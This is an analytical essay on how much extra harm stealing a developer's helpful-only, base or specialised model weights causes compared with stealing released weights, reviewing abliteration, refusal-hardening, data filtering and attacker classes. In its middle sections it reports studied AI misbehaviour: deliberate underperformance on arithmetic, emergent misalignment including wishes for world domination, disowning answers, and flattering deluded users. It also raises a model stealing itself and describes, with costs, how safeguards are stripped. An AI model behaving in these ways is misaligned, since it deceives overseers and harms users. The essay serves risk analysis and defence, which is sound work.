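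Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, wanted a model that could grade other models' answers under any safety policy. An ordinary assistant does this badly because it applies the policy it learned in its own training. Their method, RAIL, trains a base model as an assistant without teaching it to refuse, so there is little to remove afterwards. They compared three versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, including an ordinary assistant they had stripped by retraining it with a method published in 2023.

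| Version of the 8-billion-parameter model | Requests refused (%) | Broad knowledge exam | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 53.0 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 49.4 |
| Built as helpful-only (RAIL) | 15.1 | 63.5 | 66.3 | 47.7 |
| Ordinary assistant, stripped afterwards | 21.6 | 63.0 | 23.4 | 34.0 |

This is close to the comparison that matters for theft, and the model built as helpful-only did much better. The stripped version refused somewhat more often and lost almost two thirds of its score in school mathematics, though its knowledge was intact. But the stripping method was crude compared with the careful method used to build the helpful-only model. Halloran edited the weights of another 8-billion-parameter Llama instead of retraining it and found almost no loss of ability. The ordinary assistant was also a weak starting point, since it refused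 only about half of the test requests, some of which were harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous.

Ko and colleagues also tested the models on hard factual questions. The ordinary assistant left 20 percent unanswered and the RAIL model only 2.4 percent, but the RAIL model got just 4.8 percent of its attempts right, about the same share as the ordinary assistant. The stripped version got 3.6 percent right. Ko and colleagues concede that their filter cannot tell refusals from admissions of ignorance, so training data without refusals also lacks examples of admitting ignorance. A thief who wanted reliable facts from such a model would get many more wrong answers than from one that sometimes declined to answer.

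A thief who has only the released model can't use RAIL, because the method needs the base model from before the company's post-training. Someone who stole the base model could use RAIL, but a large model would require far more computing power than the eight GPUs Ko and colleagues used.

### How dependable helpful-only models are

A model that scores well and rarely refuses may still not behave sensibly. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, working with MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, looked for side effects in five existing helpful-only models. Three were Anthropic's versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two, made outside Anthropic, were the Jinx version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and an abliterated version of a newer Qwen model.

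One risk was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly in general. The researchers tested for it with eight open-ended questions from earlier work. Jinx often gave severely misaligned answers, which suggested dangerous or criminal acts to users, expressed a wish for world domination and sometimes included invented instructions to disregard human laws. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely, and most of those expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help people better. The abliterated Qwen also showed some misalignment.

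Among the newer Claude models, the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 refused some. After complying, Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx often disowned their answers if the user asked about them. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly on simple arithmetic much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5 when researchers gave the models a goal and then information suggesting that a good score would interfere with it. All five models except Sonnet 4.5 supported users who described delusions. Most also kept helping with harmful requests when their standing instructions told them to refuse, though they obeyed other instructions.

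The researchers also tested the models on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, counting an answer as censored if the model refused or gave the Communist Party's line. With reasoning switched on, the ordinary newer Qwen gave censored answers 93.5 percent of the time, and 72.5 percent of all its answers followed the party line. After abliteration, both figures were 96.5 percent, so most of the refusals had become party-line answers. Jinx gave censored answers 55 percent of the time, and the three helpful-only Claude models between 0 and 6.7 percent. A stripped model can therefore keep biases from its original training that its refusals used to hide.

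To find out where such faults come from, the researchers made their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and two Qwen models. Training the models to comply with harmful requests was enough to produce most of the same faults. Training on a matched amount of harmless data did not produce serious misalignment, so the cause seems to be the examples of compliance and not the extra training itself.

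After being retrained on a written description of the character a helpful-only model should have, the models were less misaligned and more willing to refuse when instructed to. They seldom disowned their answers, and they still complied with harmful requests when not instructed otherwise. However, they continued to agree with deluded users, and the most thoroughly trained versions deliberately did badly at arithmetic more often than the ordinary models did.

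A thief is unlikely to mind some of these faults, such as a model that can't be told to refuse. Leftover refusals would matter more, because he would have to strip the stolen helpful-only model after all. Flattery is also a problem for anyone planning something difficult, since the model may approve a plan that will fail. Fafuła's *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* found a related problem in stripped models, which made more optimistic forecasts. The original models had not refused once in 10,800 decisions on the same task, so the optimism was a side effect of the stripping.

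Further training can make a helpful-only model less predictable. OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3-mini to give wrong information or insecure code, and the resulting misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version. A thief would be more likely to train for correct answers, which did not cause emergent misalignment in OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments. But a thief who trained a stolen model to write flawed code might get a model that also behaved badly in other ways.

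None of this shows that a developer's version is more dependable than a good stripped copy. The Claude models did better than Jinx and the abliterated Qwen on several measures, but they were different models to begin with, and the researchers do not know how developers trained most existing versions. A capable thief could try the same character training on stolen weights, while a less capable one would depend on how much care the developer had taken, which evidently varied between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

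### Models trained to be as dangerous as possible

A developer may also keep a version with extra training in a dangerous subject, to measure the worst that an attacker could make of the model. Unlike with a helpful-only model, the developer tries to raise this version's ability as well as its willingness. OpenAI made two such versions before releasing gpt-oss-120b, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on computing to improve it. They did not publish how much OpenAI itself spent.

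The biology version did much better than the released model on many tests. On a set of written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the biology version beat the experts' score of about 20 percent. It was still below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that. On four further tests run by SecureBio, the biology version scored about as well as OpenAI's o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1-0528.

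Wallace and colleagues compared this version with a helpful-only o3 on OpenAI's own biology tests. It beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. They attributed most of its improvement to removing refusals and using a web browser. The specialised training therefore seems to have added only a little to what a helpful-only model with a browser could do.

In cybersecurity the extra training achieved even less. The released model never refused the test tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the specialised version improved by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model tested completed any task without hints. Many failures came from general weaknesses such as using time poorly or giving up early. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that cybersecurity training did not fix these, because gpt-oss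 had already had extensive general training for long tasks. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. That many attempts might be practical against copies of software on the attacker's own machines, but would probably expose the attacker on a live system.

o3 itself was below OpenAI's High level, which in biology means that a model could give novices significant help in making known biological threats. The specialised versions of gpt-oss-120b stayed below it too, and OpenAI kept them to itself. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the version published at a conference in 2026, Wallace et al. (2026) concluded more cautiously that the net new harm from the release was limited.

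METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release under a confidentiality agreement (METR, 2025). It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR counted eight. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them, so METR could not find out what score would have counted as High. The review excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biotechnology company that might retrain the model heavily and then publish the weights.

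Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and their software tools were basic, so a better-equipped team might have got more out of the model. They also compared their specialised versions with other open models without that training, which understates how dangerous the other models could be. The result applies to a 2025 model that was already behind the best closed ones. Extra training might add more to a stronger model, particularly if its developer had a lot of expert data.

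### How much more the pre-mitigation versions are worth

A helpful-only model is worth more than the released weights to a thief who strips models badly. In the 8-billion-parameter test, bad stripping lowered school mathematics scores by about 40 points. For a competent thief, the helpful-only model saves roughly the cost of stripping the released one and checking the result. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss suggests that a team with a developer's resources can strip a model with little loss of ability. For closed frontier models, only the developers could make this comparison, by stripping the released version with an outsider's tools and testing it against their in-house helpful-only version.

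A base model still needs post-training, so it probably isn't worth more than the released model to most thieves. It may also refuse some requests. When the Anthropic Fellows researchers taught open base models to follow instructions using only mathematics problems, some of the models still refused harmful requests. Base models that the researchers trained to comply often became more misaligned than models that had already had safety training. A rival AI laboratory might still want the base model as a starting point for its own assistant.

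The specialised version is the hardest for a thief to reproduce. Stripping a released model costs hundreds of dollars, while OpenAI assumed that an attacker might spend millions on specialised training and would also need expert data. A thief who stole the finished model would need neither. In OpenAI's test, however, the training only modestly improved the model's ability in biology and did not measurably improve it in cybersecurity. GPT-5.6-Cyber may be a more valuable target, but OpenAI's published figures measure only its willingness to help.

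## What changes if the released model lacks the dangerous knowledge or resists stripping?

In most of the cases so far, the released weights contained nearly everything the helpful-only version could do, and a thief only had to remove the refusals. Stealing the released model differs far more from stealing the helpful-only version if the released model never learned the dangerous material, because removing refusals can't recover knowledge the model lacks. A thief would then want whichever other version still has it. Developers can also leave the knowledge in the released model and try to make its refusals harder to remove, which makes any version without that defence more valuable to steal.

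### Leaving dangerous material out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without dangerous biology. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on biology with possible weapons uses, then searched the training text for them. The strict filter deleted every document containing two or more of the terms, under 10 percent of the total. For the last phase of training, a milder version sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored almost half of them. The screening used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

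The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made another version in which the model never sees the four options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

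O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on the kind of documents they had removed. After 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the models still resisted relearning the material. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal handling of a dangerous subject. It failed quickly even when the researchers trained the model on harmless Wikipedia text, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

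The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly a hundred dollars to rent, too little to stop a thief. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands, but they expect good training data to be the bottleneck. WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which contain only stand-ins for real weapons material. How much real material a thief would need is unknown.

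A thief might not have to retrain the model, because he could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. In another test, the researchers asked 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular research paper. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. They point out that someone who can find the right document gains little from the model, because he could read it himself. That is more reassuring for a single fact than for a long project, where a strong model could combine many documents that the thief had collected but did not understand.

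*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from existing studies that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxic language. Casper and colleagues add that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective, though developers disclose too little about their filters to explain why. They leave open whether filtering can limit hacking ability, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It is also unknown whether a model can work out dangerous facts from the harmless text that remains. The 6.9-billion-parameter models are weak evidence on that point because they were not competitive with other open models of their size, and a frontier model would be much better at inferring missing facts.

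### Confining the knowledge to parts that a developer can delete

Data filtering depends on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the hazardous biology, but that more than half of the material it flagged was not hazardous biology. They instead trained their model on all the data and controlled where in the model the knowledge was stored.

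They trained a small model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, treating biology as the dangerous subject. In each layer, they reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 units that do much of the other processing. Text labelled as biology could change only these reserved parts. For a tenth of the other text, they switched the reserved parts off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining text could change any of the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero, which removed most of the model's knowledge of biology.

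This method, selective gradient masking, works well despite labelling mistakes. Once the reserved parts hold some biology, the model uses them to process other biology text, so unlabelled biology mostly changes those parts too. The researchers tested this on a smaller model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to delete, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much from those tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, although the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

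The researchers had to retrain the Wikipedia model for 350 steps, using 92 million tokens of biology, to restore the deleted biology. A model trained with their strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, took 350 steps too. A model that learned biology normally and then had it suppressed by RMU, a standard "unlearning" method, recovered in 50 steps. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the 3.7 billion tokens of training text, so restoring it took about two thirds as much biology as the original training data contained. A thief who needs that much data is close to teaching the model the subject from the beginning.

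These figures are for models thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The researchers measured how well the models predicted biology text but didn't test them for dangerous capabilities. They expect that, as with filtering, a user could get around the deletion by putting the missing information in the prompt.

For theft, the more important difference is whether the developer ends up with an unfiltered model. A developer that filters its data needs a second pretraining run to get one, and may decide against it. Selective gradient masking produces both versions in a single run that uses about 6 percent more computing, because the full model exists until someone deletes the reserved parts. Shilov and colleagues present this as an advantage, since trusted users such as biosecurity researchers could have the full version. But thieves could also target the full version, which might never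 have existed with ordinary filtering.

### Doing the same to a model that already exists

Selective gradient masking has to start with pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for finished models. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks ("experts") and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX copies the experts that dangerous text uses more than ordinary text does, and weakens the originals. It then continues training so that dangerous text changes only the copies and ordinary text changes only the originals. After that, it deletes the copies and applies RMU lightly to remove remaining dangerous knowledge.

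They did this to three open models. In a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, cutting out the new experts lowered the score on WMDP-Bio by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a broad knowledge exam by less than 3. After 250 million tokens of further ordinary training, the REX model's WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4 to 42.8 percent, where guessing would score about 25. With the best of nine rival methods, the score rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, close to the original model's 83.2.

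The further training in this test imitated a developer finishing its product, not an attack. Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before the training and cut them out again afterward, so that cutting them out would also remove most of any dangerous knowledge the model had picked up. A thief would have only the reduced model, and would train it on dangerous material without the removable experts to absorb what it learned. The result is therefore weak evidence of how long REX would withstand a thief's training.

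REX also gives the developer two versions of the model, a full one for authorised users and a reduced one for the public. They differ only in the removable experts and the part of the router that points to them. With selective gradient masking, the two versions differ only in the reserved weights. If the developer publishes the reduced model, or a thief already has it, the thief needs only the missing part to rebuild the full model. That part could be a small file, which would be easier to copy unnoticed than a whole set of weights.

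### Making the refusals harder to remove

The other defences leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and protect its refusals. Most target abliteration, which finds the refusal direction by comparing the model's average activity on harmful requests with its average activity on harmless ones.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) corrupts that comparison by rewriting a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests also set off a large signal unrelated to refusing. The attacker's tool finds this decoy and removes it, leaving the refusals in place. Each run takes about two minutes on one GPU. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded after standard abliteration from 85 to 1.8 percent. Against Heretic, an automated tool that requires no expertise, it reduced the share from 88.7 to 18 percent. An attacker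 who knew about the decoys and repeated the comparison several times still succeeded with 65 percent of harmful requests.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to keep attackers from finding the refusal direction. They retrain the model until harmful and harmless requests produce similar activity along that direction, while training it to keep refusing the harmful ones. They tested their method and six others against five attacks on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and theirs had the best average score across the models. The score included measures of coherence and directness, because a model that produces gibberish would otherwise count as safe.

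The wording of the refusals may matter as well. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that refusals in a 1-billion-parameter model were harder to remove when the training examples began in many different ways than when they all began with something like "I'm sorry". This fits the idea that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Varying the openings would take a developer almost no effort, but the evidence that it helps comes from one small model.

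None of these three papers tests an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples. Muhamed and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from their threat model because, they reason, most people who strip open models use ready-made tools. Brugere and colleagues treat it as a separate threat. Leaving out fine-tuning is sensible for open-weight models, which anyone can download. But a thief able to steal and run a frontier model is unlikely to depend on ready-made tools, and fine-tuning is inexpensive.

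*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a way to make a model resist fine-tuning on a forbidden skill. The developer briefly trains a copy of the model on the skill to see which internal gates the learning passes through, then discards the copy and pushes the same gates in the original model into a range where training hardly affects them. A thief might still be able to teach the model the skill by other routes, since the method seals only the gates that mattered in the trial. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that a defence can at most make this sufficiently burdensome.

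### A model that gives wrong answers once stripped

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals and tries to make the stripped model untrustworthy. He trains the model under simulated abliteration so that, once stripped, it answers dangerous requests fluently but gets an essential detail wrong. Until then, it refuses as before. To test the principle, he trained a model to write a harmless marker phrase only when stripped. The phrase appeared in 0.55 percent of its answers before stripping and 99.98 percent afterwards.

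Seven of the eight models he tried it on met the criteria he had set in advance. After stripping, 51 to 90 percent of their answers to dangerous chemistry and biology requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models stripped without the defence. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, did most of the judging.

An attacker can overcome some of this by asking the same question many times and combining the answers. In tests of only 24 requests per model, combining 64 answers per question produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3 percent of requests on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 62.5 percent on a 27-billion-parameter one. Russinovich also fine-tuned the stripped 14-billion-parameter model on 100 unchecked answers from a different stripped model that anyone can download. The share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83.4 to 29.5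 percent, but the repaired model still got fewer details right than a stripped model that had never had the defence (38 percent compared with 53 percent).

The defence could also endanger people who innocently use a modified copy of the model, because it could give them confident falsehoods, and a wrong procedure may be more hazardous than the correct one. In an audit, Russinovich found a potential increase in hazard in 6.9 percent of the defended models' answers, compared with 1.3 percent of the answers that undefended models got wrong by themselves. He does not consider the method ready for safe deployment.

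The defence fails if the attacker can also get the original model. Russinovich therefore recommends it for new models, of which no undefended copy is public, and assumes that the developer keeps the original private. Muhamed and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker has no access to the model from before they added the decoys. That is true of anyone who downloads an open-weight model, but a thief inside the developer's network may find the original stored beside the defended version, or a helpful-only version made from it, which would have neither refusals nor decoys. The helpful-only version would spare the thief from working out which of the defended model's answers to trust, so the undefended copy becomes more worth stealing as the defence improves.

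### What developers have done so far

O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had said exactly what they removed, how much, or whether the filtering worked. OpenAI's description of its filters for GPT-5.6 is similarly general.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer case of a model that its developer trained to lack a capability. On the company's own hacking test, it missed twice as many points as a similar version without the risk-reduction measures, but it kept most of the ability. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, produced near-ignorance in biology. The difference fits the suspicion that hacking skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming, though some of it may also come from the tests, since Moonshot measured whether a model could do a task and O'Brien and colleagues measured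 which facts it knew.

Moonshot must have had the stronger version, at least while it ran the comparison. It is unclear whether Moonshot kept it afterwards. A thief who could choose would prefer the stronger version but, judging by these figures, would lose little by taking the other.

American companies have also separated their public and restricted models in ways that protect less against theft. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so a thief would gain as much from stealing either. OpenAI's published figures don't show whether ordinary Sol lacks any of GPT-5.6-Cyber's skill.

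### From many copies to one

Suppose a developer serves its model from 20 sites and keeps a helpful-only version on one test cluster, and that each year there is an independent 1 percent chance that weights will be stolen from each of these 21 places. If the released model has the dangerous knowledge and its refusals are easy to remove, a theft from any of them gives the thief the capability. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 19 percent.

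The developer then filters the released model so well that it lacks the dangerous knowledge, but trains an unfiltered version for testing and keeps it only on the test cluster. A thief can no longer get the capability from the 20 serving sites, only from the test cluster, so the yearly chance of losing it falls to 1 percent. Even if the test cluster were five times as likely to leak as a serving site, because more people log in to it or outside testers have accounts there, the developer would still be much less likely to lose the capability than before.

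The calculation ignores that once thieves learn only one cluster holds the capability, those who want it will concentrate on that cluster, and its chance of a leak will rise above 1 percent. It also assumes that the filter worked completely. If the filtered model kept most of the ability, as Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have done, all 20 serving sites would still be worth targeting. And if the developer would not otherwise have had a version with the knowledge, training one for comparison creates the only copy there is to steal.

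A developer may be able to serve trusted users without a second model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt, a company could connect it to a restricted database for vetted researchers and leave the database disconnected for everyone else. The company would then have to guard a collection of documents instead of a second set of weights. A thief would need both the documents and a capable model to get the same help, although an expert might find the documents useful enough on their own.

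## For which thieves does the difference matter?

The better a developer protects its released model, the more a thief gains by taking the helpful-only version instead, unless the thief can remove the protections. Some thieves can do that easily, and others have no use for answers to dangerous questions. The extra harm from stealing a helpful-only model therefore depends on who ends up with it, who may not be the original thief.

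### Why anyone would steal weights

Dave Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists motives for theft. The post is short and, he says, hastily written, so it is best read as a list of possibilities.

Only one of the motives depends directly on refusals. Thieves could fine-tune away a stolen model's safety training and use the result, which Banerjee calls a helpful-only model, for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. He does not consider that the developer may already have a helpful-only model that thieves could steal.

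Refusals matter less for the other motives. A lagging country might steal a developer's internal-only model to speed up its own AI research. Banerjee's example is a model that makes research five times as fast. Ordinary research seldom triggers a refusal. Activists who believe that all models should be public might steal one to publish it. A misaligned model might even steal itself, by copying itself to computers where nobody monitored it.

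Thieves might also sell the weights to another state. Banerjee suggests a price above $100 million but gives three reasons to doubt it:

- Open-weight models may be only a few months behind the frontier.
- A buyer could not make money by selling access to the model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs.
- The weights reveal the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) but little else about how the developer built it.

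He also assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy. Such a country could remove the model's safeguards itself, so it would have little reason to pay more for the helpful-only version.

The second doubt is weaker for a model without refusals. The developer does not sell access to such a model to the general public, so someone selling access to a stolen one would not be competing with the developer on price. They would compete instead with hosts of open-weight models that have had their refusals removed, which anyone can download.

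### Who could steal, strip and run a model

RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on the theft of research methods, uses the same classes.

The last column of the table, which is not from RAND, shows how long each budget would rent two eight-GPU machines at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Together, the two machines have enough memory to hold a model the size of Kimi K3.

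| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget, up to | Rental time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | $1,000 | 21 hours |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | 9 days |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | 2.4 years |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | 100 people, a year | $10 million | 24 years |
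| OC5 | The strongest states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | No practical limit |

These budgets are meant to gauge attackers' ability to steal weights, not to use them, but they show how little stripping a model's safeguards costs by comparison. Stripping a trillion-parameter open model has cost less than $500 in computing, which even an OC1 attacker could pay. Outsiders who can break into a well-defended AI company could almost certainly afford it too, though they would also need someone with the skill to do it.

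Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, thinks that refusals hardly protect a stolen model because a thief can fine-tune them away. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he says that trained-in guardrails "don't really matter" and that running a stolen model takes little machine-learning knowledge compared with training one. RAND's study names only two prerequisites for abusing stolen weights: the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights. It estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, but that estimate is from 2024 and for older models.

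If Nevo is right, a stolen helpful-only model is no more dangerous than a stolen released one, whoever the thief is. That is roughly true when the thief is a state intelligence service. According to Nevo, most countries can manage OC4 operations at best, but even those involve about a hundred specialists. A service of that size could remove a released model's safeguards and use it for surveillance, hacking or weapons research, so stealing a helpful-only version would save it some days of work.

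Banerjee also thinks a state would be unlikely to publish the weights or sell access to them, since being exposed as the thief would damage its diplomatic relations. The developer could recognise its own model, for instance by having trained it to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. After a state theft, therefore, probably only one capable actor would hold the stolen model, at least at first.

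A rival developer would gain even less from the helpful-only version. Its staff already know how to train assistants, and it would have to restore refusals in anything it sold to the public. It might want the training methods more than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards.

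Criminal groups mostly want money. They could try to ransom the weights back to the developer or use the model for fraud and hacking. Skilled hackers may not know how to alter models, but a group with an OC3 budget could hire someone who does. The group could also test a model stripped of its safeguards on its own tasks, since it is easy to tell whether an exploit works.

A terrorist group is in a different position, although RAND puts well-resourced ones in the same class. It might have nobody able to remove the safeguards from a very large model, and it might not risk hiring an outsider. If it wanted a biological weapon, it also could not easily tell whether removing the safeguards had made the model's advice worse. A tested helpful-only model would avoid both problems.

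Such a group would probably need an insider to get the weights. RAND counts insiders as OC3 because they have little money or hacking skill but a great deal of access. Nevo illustrates the risk with a company that lets 50 people read the weights and is 98 percent sure of each of them. The chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. The 98 percent is his guess, and the calculation treats each person's decision as independent.

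An outside hacker may have to take whichever copy he can reach, but an insider may be able to choose. An insider with access to both versions who wanted to cause harm, or to sell to a buyer who did, would take the helpful-only one. If he published it, anyone could download it, but most people could not run a model of that size. Those who could would mostly be companies, universities and well-equipped enthusiasts, many of whom could also remove the safeguards from the mitigated version.

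### Counting the extra harm

The comparison can be written as a sum over everyone who ends up with the model:

$$\Delta H = \sum_i (1 - s_i)\, h_i$$

Here ΔH is the extra harm from stealing the helpful-only model instead of the released one. For each holder *i*, *h* is the harm that person or group could do with a model that does not refuse. It is zero for people who cannot run the model and have nobody to run it for them. *s* is 1 if the holder could otherwise have used a stripped copy of the released model, and 0 if not. Only holders who could use the helpful-only model but could not have used a stripped copy of the released model add to the total.

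The numbers in these examples are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. Suppose a state service steals the model and could do 500 units of harm with it. The service could also have stripped the safeguards from the released model, so *s* is 1 and the extra harm is zero, no matter how much harm the service could do.

Now suppose somebody publishes the weights. Twenty groups would misuse the model and have the machines to run it, and each could do 1 unit of harm. Fifteen of them could remove its safeguards and five could not. Another 10,000 people would misuse the model but can neither run it nor remove its safeguards. Each could do 0.01 units of harm, or 100 units in total. If nobody runs the model for these people, they add no harm, and publishing a version without safeguards does 5 units more harm than publishing one with them, all from the five groups that could not remove them.

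Even this small figure may be too high, because almost anyone with the machines and skills to run a stolen frontier model can also remove its safeguards. The five groups that can run one but not remove its safeguards may not exist.

One reply is that, after a public leak, people no longer need to run the model themselves, because hosts can run it for them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s AI agent went ‘rogue’ and hacked another company* reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face investigated a break-in using GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own servers. Its usual commercial AI tools would not help because the investigation meant feeding them real attack code. But Hugging Face specialises in hosting models and was using this one for its own work, so the case is only indirect evidence that criminals would run a stolen model for paying customers.

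Hosting makes a leak more harmful, but it does not necessarily widen the gap between leaking the helpful-only model and leaking the released one. A host that can run the released model can probably strip it, and the customers can then use the stripped copy. The extra harm depends on whether anyone does this and shares the result:

| What happens after the leak | Extra harm from the helpful-only version |
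|---|---|
| No hosting, and each group strips the model for itself or goes without | 5 |
| Hosts that cannot strip the model serve the 10,000, and the other groups keep their stripped copies private | 105 |
| One group publishes a stripped copy at once, and hosts serve it to everyone | 0 |
| The same, but the stripped copy takes a week to appear | About 2 |
| Nobody manages to strip the released model | 120 |

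The fourth row assumes that the model would otherwise be useful for a year, so leaking the helpful-only version brings forward a week's share of 120 units.

Adding 10,000 potential customers can raise the extra harm from 5 to 105 or reduce it to zero, depending on whether at least one capable holder removes the released model's safeguards and passes it on. People routinely do this with open-weight models. Hosting sites would probably remove a stolen model if its developer complained, but copies could still circulate elsewhere.

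Developers may also make refusals harder to remove. Suppose each of the 20 groups has only a one in five chance of removing them. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 percent, so the expected extra harm is only about 1.4 units. A single terrorist group with the same one in five chance fails 80 percent of the time. If it could do 50 units of harm, stealing the helpful-only version adds 40 units on average, far more than in the leak, because no other group can remove the refusals if it fails.

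The groups' attempts would not be fully independent, since a defence that defeats one skilled team is likely to defeat others. If the released model never learned the dangerous material, all 20 groups could fail, and the extra harm would approach the full 120 units. A state might fail too, although it would be better able than most to find the missing data and retrain the model.

The formula also treats stripping as all or nothing. If the state's stripped copy were 5 percent less useful than the helpful-only version, the state would lose 25 of its 500 units, and the extra harm would be 25 units instead of zero. In tests on small models, editing the weights has caused a similarly small loss, though the loss may be larger on long projects. However, some holders could use jailbreaks to get past the released model's refusals without stripping it, so the examples overstate the difference.

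I think the invented numbers are useful mainly for comparing kinds of theft. When it is easy to strip the mitigations from the released model, stealing the helpful-only version adds little in any kind of theft. When stripping them is hard but possible, the helpful-only version matters most to a thief who works alone, lacks skilled help and wants the model for something the released version refuses. Such thieves are also the least able to steal weights from outside, so this kind of harm is most likely to come through an insider.

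### Thefts so far

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. None appears to have become public between then and early October 2026. In the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's models targeted the answers to a hacking test, not another company's weights.

However, in 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Nevo discusses both in Rodriguez and Harris's interview. In 2023 somebody published Meta's original Llama model, which Meta was already giving to almost anyone who asked and planned to release anyway. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's clients anonymously uploaded Miqu, a Mistral model more capable than those the company had made public.

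Both leaks apparently came from people the developers had given access to, and neither company had guarded the weights closely. That may be why the International AI Safety Report does not count them as thefts. But they do show that one person with a copy can easily make a model permanently public.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that states haven't stolen model weights. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers linked to Russian intelligence got into more than 200 organisations, including Microsoft and parts of the American government. Nevo says they had about 14 months of undetected access. Another state could have copied a company's weights in the same way without the company knowing.

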